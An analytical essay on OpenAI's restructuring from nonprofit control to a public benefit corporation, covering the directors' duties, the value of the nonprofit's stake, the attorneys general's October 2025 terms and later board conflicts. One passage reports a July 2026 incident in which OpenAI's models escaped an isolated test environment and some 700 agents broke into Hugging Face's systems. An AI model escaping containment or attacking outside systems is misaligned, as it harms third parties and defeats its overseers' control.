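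OpenAI could answer that the new company would carry on the mission as its public benefit. Chan Loui called such a commitment "purely aspirational", which is a little too strong, because the directors of a public benefit corporation do have to weigh the benefit. But the public cannot enforce that duty. Not for Private Gain points out that only shareholders could sue over the balance the directors struck, and shareholders have a financial incentive to tip it towards profit.

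It is also doubtful that nonprofit control put investors off. OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion while the nonprofit was in charge, although the investors were counting on a conversion. According to Not for Private Gain, OpenAI had told a court that investors found its capped profit interests unfamiliar, but it never explained why simplifying them required removing the nonprofit. In May 2025 OpenAI told California's attorney general that the nonprofit would keep control after all, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nonprofit control kept OpenAI from raising enough money for its mission.

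The dispute therefore depends mostly on whether the purpose is to build AGI or to make sure that AGI benefits everyone. A severe shortage of capital could make the first purpose impracticable, but under the second it is a reason to look for another method. The certificate favours the second reading. Even a court that agreed with OpenAI on this could have rejected the December plan, because health care and education were so far from the original purpose.

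### What the nonprofit would have given up

Before selling, the board would have had to work out what the sale included, such as the nonprofit's claim on profits above the cap. In late 2024, Chan Loui calculated that if Microsoft had invested $10 billion and its returns were capped at 100 times that amount, it could receive $1 trillion before reaching the cap.

Chan Loui's figure probably overstates Microsoft's cap. OpenAI announced the hundredfold limit in 2019 for its first round of investors. The Fletcher School at Tufts University describes Microsoft's limit as 100 times its *initial* investment, which was $1 billion, so the cap would have been $100 billion. The petition gives a figure of $92 billion, about seven times Microsoft's total investment of $13 billion. The full terms are not public, but both figures are around a tenth of Chan Loui's.

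A lower cap would make the nonprofit's claim more valuable, because money would start to reach it sooner. The claim was worth almost nothing if OpenAI did moderately well and an enormous amount if it did spectacularly well. Suppose there was a 5 percent chance that profits would exceed all the caps by $2 trillion, and otherwise the nonprofit would get nothing. Its claim would have an expected value of $100 billion, before any discount for the wait. With a 1 percent chance, the figure would be $20 billion. Nobody could estimate such odds with much confidence. But Chan Loui thought the investors' request to remove the cap suggested they believed profits might reach it.

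On February 10, 2025, Elon Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's stake. Press reports had suggested that OpenAI planned to compensate the nonprofit with $30 billion to $40 billion. Chan Loui argued that once OpenAI announced it would pay the nonprofit for its interest, the board had to consider other offers, though it did not have to accept them. It would need to compare the money, the bidder's credibility and the effect on the charitable purpose. Musk said the nonprofit would return to its original purpose, which on paper was easier to defend than a move into health care and education. Altman publicly refused the offer at once, but the decision belonged to the board, which rejected it later that week.

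Chan Loui thought Musk's bid set "kind of a floor" for the valuation, and the petition also treats it as one. The bid is fairly weak evidence of what the stake was worth. Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and was suing OpenAI, so he may have been willing to overpay, or may have mainly wanted to make the restructuring more expensive. He also had not said whether he was offering cash.

The bid may also have been too low. It was about 62 percent of the $156 billion valuation Chan Loui was using in November, but only 37 percent of the $260 billion valuation that SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, was discussing for a new investment. At the least, the board would have had trouble defending a price of $30 billion to $40 billion without explaining why Musk's figure was wrong.

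Control is harder still to price. Buyers usually pay a premium for a controlling stake, and Chan Loui had heard figures of up to 40 percent, which would add $16 billion to a stake worth $40 billion. But that premium reflects what control is worth to someone who wants to make money from it. The nonprofit needed control so that it could, for example, delay a dangerous product, and Chan Loui called its position inside the company "in a way priceless". That is hard to reconcile with the condition that the nonprofit receive fair market value for losing control. A fair price would keep investors from underpaying, but the directors would still have to decide whether the money could serve the nonprofit's purpose as well as control had.

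Not for Private Gain argues that no sum could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control. It compares the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes. The comparison assumes that the charity could have directed the project. OpenAI's nonprofit may not have had that power, since it dismissed its chief executive and had to take him back within days. If its control was mostly nominal, selling it would have done little harm to the nonprofit's purpose, and a large sum of money might have done more good.

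Legal control matters even when the board is weak, because a stronger board may later use it and the attorneys general can enforce the duties that come with it. After a sale under the December plan, the attorneys general could still have made sure that the nonprofit spent its money properly, but the people building AGI would no longer have answered to a charity.

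## How the analysis was used in the dispute over OpenAI's restructuring

Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz ended their article hoping that a government authority would look into OpenAI. By November 2024, when OpenAI was preparing to end the nonprofit's control of its business, two were doing so. Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that Delaware's attorney general had written to OpenAI saying the office needed to review the change, and that she had heard California's attorney general was in talks with the company. She found this encouraging but did not claim the article had prompted it. Both offices were already responsible for overseeing the charity, and OpenAI's plans gave them an obvious reason to act.

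### Who used the article

Wiblin mentioned the article when he introduced Chan Loui to his listeners, but most of their conversation concerned a plan that OpenAI announced after the article was written. Chan Loui listed five protections that she thought OpenAI had carefully built into its structure: control by the nonprofit, a board committed to the charitable purpose, a majority of independent directors, capped profits, and a rule that denied investors any rights to AGI. The restructuring removed the profit caps and the rule on AGI.

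In April 2025 the podcast *Capitalisn't* introduced Chan Loui as an author of the article. In that episode, Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), the economist Luigi Zingales asked what would happen to a director who violated the duty to the charitable purpose. Chan Loui answered that an attorney general could remove the board, and that directors could be sued and perhaps fined but probably had insurance. Zingales concluded that the penalty was "basically nothing", and she largely agreed. This is a weakness in the article's approach, which relies mainly on directors' fiduciary duty, because a director who gives in to investors has little to fear personally.

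Zingales's co-host, Bethany McLean, asked whether OpenAI had already lost the power to shape AGI, now that so many others were building it. Chan Loui replied that the law would then require the closest available substitute for the original purpose. She suggested that a truly independent nonprofit might even decide that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic was doing a better job and give it the nonprofit's resources.

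Legal scholars have used the article more narrowly. Eldar and Ørberg cite it for the history of OpenAI's move from a pure nonprofit to a capped-profit structure, but their proposal to protect nonprofit boards from investors does not come from the article.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, makes an argument close to one of the article's. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz had discounted the employees' letter of November 2023 because its signatories stood to make money. The chapter calls such people "superstakeholders", a term that covers employees, suppliers and others with a large stake in a startup's future profits. OpenAI had designed its structure to resist shareholders, but it depended on scarce researchers and on Microsoft's computers, and it had given both the researchers and Microsoft a reason to want profit. The chapter explains the board's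 defeat better than the article does because it identifies whom the directors needed to keep.

### The attorneys general and the open letter

Besides writing to OpenAI, Delaware's attorney general filed a brief in Musk's federal lawsuit saying that the office was investigating the restructuring. This surprised Chan Loui because Delaware usually leaves companies alone. California declined to join the lawsuit but requested documents from OpenAI. It also refused to let Musk sue on the state's behalf, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). That removed one way for an outsider to bring a claim for the charity.

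The timing made the attorneys general even more important. Investors wanted the restructuring finished by the end of 2025, and the trial of Musk's claims was due the following spring. If Musk won, the court might have had to undo a completed deal, which Chan Loui told Chicago Booth Review would be very messy.

On April 17, 2025, critics of the plan sent both attorneys general the open letter Not for Private Gain. Its signatories included Zingales, the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and several former OpenAI employees. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz did not sign it, although Michael Dorff, a colleague at UCLA, did. Chan Loui later called the letter very persuasive.

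The signatories took much the same view of the directors' duty as the article, but they also cited a court case to show how an attorney general could enforce it. In 2002 the Hershey trust tried to sell its controlling stake in the chocolate company, and Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop the sale. The court doubted that even a premium would compensate the trust for losing control, since few trusts control a company of that kind.

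Besides asking for a halt to the plan, they asked the attorneys general to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision, and to make sure that the board had its own staff, budget and information. The article had explained why directors must resist pressure, and these requests were meant to enable them to do so.

### The reversal of May 2025

On May 5, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It said its board made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. This explanation is too vague to show how much any particular critic contributed, and it gives no reason to credit the article.

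The next day, in 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, Chan Loui welcomed the announcement but asked what would back up OpenAI's promise of control. She noted that OpenAI had promised to make the nonprofit a "large" shareholder, not the largest or a majority one. She did not think a majority was essential, because the nonprofit could own fewer shares and still have special rights over how the company developed AI. Her biggest question was whether the board would get full and candid information about that work. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz had also cited the board's need for such information when they defended Altman's dismissal.

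In a second letter to the attorneys general that month, Not For Private Gain (2025) explained why a shareholder's control would be weaker. As general partner and manager, the nonprofit's subsidiary could run the business directly. A controlling shareholder can normally only choose directors, sometimes remove them, and vote on fundamental changes such as a merger.

The power to remove directors would not solve the problem by itself. If the nonprofit replaced the new company's directors for putting profit ahead of the mission, their replacements would have the same legal duty to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, so they might feel bound to make the same decision. The attorneys general could not easily step in either, because their authority over the business came from the nonprofit's control of it. Not For Private Gain therefore asked for a provision in the company's certificate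 of incorporation that would put the mission first.

OpenAI set out its legal defence on May 15, in a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Its lawyers were answering the coalition's petition of April 9, not the open letter or the article. They made three main points:

1. The nonprofit was not converting or selling anything. It would have the sole power to appoint the new company's directors and could remove them at any time.
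2. The nonprofit had not diverted its charitable assets. It had transferred some of them to the business in 2019, in return for a stake that an independent valuation put at fair market value.
3. A charity may let employees and investors profit from a business that advances its purpose. The lawyers gave the example of the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the company behind the Firefox browser.

The first point was accurate by then, but the petitioners had written a month earlier, when OpenAI still planned to end nonprofit control. The third point is also correct but incomplete. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz never objected to a charity owning a business, only to letting the business's profits override the charity's purpose.

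OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the old structure had always subordinated profit to the mission, but that the new company's directors would have to balance the mission, the interests of people the company affected, and the interests of shareholders. In effect, they conceded that the people running the business would no longer have to put the nonprofit's purpose first, even though the nonprofit would keep its power. The lawyers also described the mission as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity", a reading that Chan Loui and Horwitz had rejected.

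The lawyers rejected the petitioners' claim that employees had supported Altman for the money, saying there was "zero support" for it. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz make the milder point that the signatories stood to make money, which holds even if every one of them was sincere.

### The terms of October 2025

The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in late October 2025, after obtaining 20 concessions. California's concessions are set out in a memorandum of understanding and Delaware's in a statement of no objection. The table summarises the main changes as described in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

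| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full management control | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the directors and can veto decisions on safety and security |
| Priority of the mission | Above profit | Balanced against profit | Above profit in safety and security decisions only |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
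| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No such right by default | No such right |

The nonprofit can appoint directors because it holds a special class of shares, called Class N. Other shareholders can also remove directors, but they need a two-thirds vote and can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or create new shares that carry votes on directors. The nonprofit's warrant will give it additional shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

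The company's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they make decisions about safety and security. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk, and it can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

### Power and duty in the new company

In the earlier example, the safety team wants to delay a model that would earn a billion dollars in six months. Under the October terms, the committee can order the delay, and the company's directors must judge it by the mission alone. For this kind of decision, the restructuring preserved the priority that the article had defended.

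The committee has apparently used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence so far that the nonprofit's control is more than nominal. But Kolter's testimony did not establish how long the delays were or what they cost, and a delay that managers accept tests that control much less than dismissing a chief executive does.

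In choosing between a cheap product for the general public and an expensive one for a few large customers, directors under the old structure had to ask which better served the charitable purpose, while the new company's directors may also weigh shareholders' returns. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as another subject on which profit and the mission can conflict without the special rule for safety and security decisions clearly applying. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on what counts as such a decision, and OpenAI had not published its interpretation by September 2026.

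Eldar and Ørberg think the restructuring moved OpenAI away from a business that a nonprofit controls to carry out its mission and towards one that a nonprofit owns for income. The 26 percent stake and the end of the cap support this view, but the safety powers don't, because a charity that wanted only income would have no use for the right to block a profitable product. OpenAI may now be closer to the clothing company Patagonia, which they treat as a mixture of the two.

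A much harder test of the new duty came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". They resumed the tests on July 7, three days after agents had crashed an internal server.

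Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission, partly because of this incident. The incident is weak evidence of a breach, because the duty concerns the directors' reasons, and careless testing does not show that anyone put profit first. A separate question is whether the committee knew enough to act. OpenAI had not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures. It said the committee would oversee the investigation, and in August it announced new safeguards and slowed its training of models.

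### The same directors on two boards

Every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, part of a coalition that opposed the deal, told CalMatters there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest", as reported in LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. Critics compared the nonprofit with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a large drug company but has a fully independent board, the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported.

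The nonprofit's board had governed both the charity and the business since 2019, but in the old structure the mission came first in both roles. Since October 2025, directors who sit on both boards have had to put the mission first on the nonprofit's board and, on most subjects, balance it against profit on the company's. The nonprofit is supposed to remove company directors who neglect the mission, so these directors would be judging themselves. Not For Private Gain points out that if they were loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's special shares would mostly protect them from OpenAI's other large shareholders.

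The attorneys general tried to limit the problem by requiring the committee's chair to stay off the company's board and directors with two roles to take annual training. They also gave OpenAI a year to name a second director who would serve only the nonprofit. When Not For Private Gain published its review in September 2026, OpenAI had not named that director, though it still had until late October. In July it had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is an important OpenAI customer.

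Under the October terms, a majority of the company's directors must be independent, with no relationship that could compromise their judgement. OpenAI's old definition of independence covered only equity in OpenAI. The company's board decides which directors meet the new definition. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz had given the directors who dismissed Altman credit for having no interest in the for-profit companies. It is harder to say the same of a director whose own business relies on OpenAI.

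The warrant creates a conflict of interest that would remain even if every director were independent. It pays off only if the company grows quickly, so the nonprofit itself now has a financial reason to avoid delays. More money can serve a charity's purpose, but the committee that decides whether to hold back a model belongs to an organisation that could lose many shares by being cautious.

### Enforcement from outside

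The attorneys general can now supervise less of the business, because the nonprofit controls less of it. In return, they have specific promises to enforce and receive regular information. Members of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet them twice a year, and the company's senior executives every quarter. They also get 21 days' notice of any change that would weaken the nonprofit's rights, and can hire experts to assess it at OpenAI's expense. This funding helps with one of Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz's main worries, that regulators would lack the money to oversee OpenAI effectively.

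Bonta promised to keep "a close eye on OpenAI", and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, said her office was not shy about going to court. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well they have kept these promises, since nothing about their meetings with OpenAI is public.

Not For Private Gain reviewed the 20 commitments using public information. It lists 13 as met or presumably met and three as potentially breached: the duty to consider only the mission on safety, the independence of the company's board, and the company's promise to supply the nonprofit with staff and resources. The last criticism is the best supported. The reviewers found no sign that the nonprofit had anyone working full-time on overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The committee consists of part-time directors, who need others to tell them about a danger before they can stop it.

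OpenAI was reportedly planning a stock market listing for 2027 or sooner, which could test the arrangement further. The reviewers asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's special shares and the committee's powers would remain in place after the listing.

### A public charity with a very large stake

After the restructuring, some commentators thought that the nonprofit had become a private foundation, but Aprill rejects this view. The classification matters for control because a private foundation's holdings in a business are limited to 20 percent, and the nonprofit has 26 percent of the company. The tax on the excess can reach 200 percent, so the nonprofit would probably have to sell some of its shares if it were a private foundation.

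Private foundations, unlike public charities, must also pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year. By September 2026 the nonprofit's stake was worth close to $200 billion, so a 5 percent rule would have required it to pay out roughly $10 billion a year. In March the nonprofit had announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Its status as a public charity lets it keep its shares and its influence while giving away very little of its wealth.

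Making grants is only part of the nonprofit's job. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so the remark may mean less than Not For Private Gain suggests. Still, it is an odd description of a charity whose most important remaining power is to overrule the company on safety.
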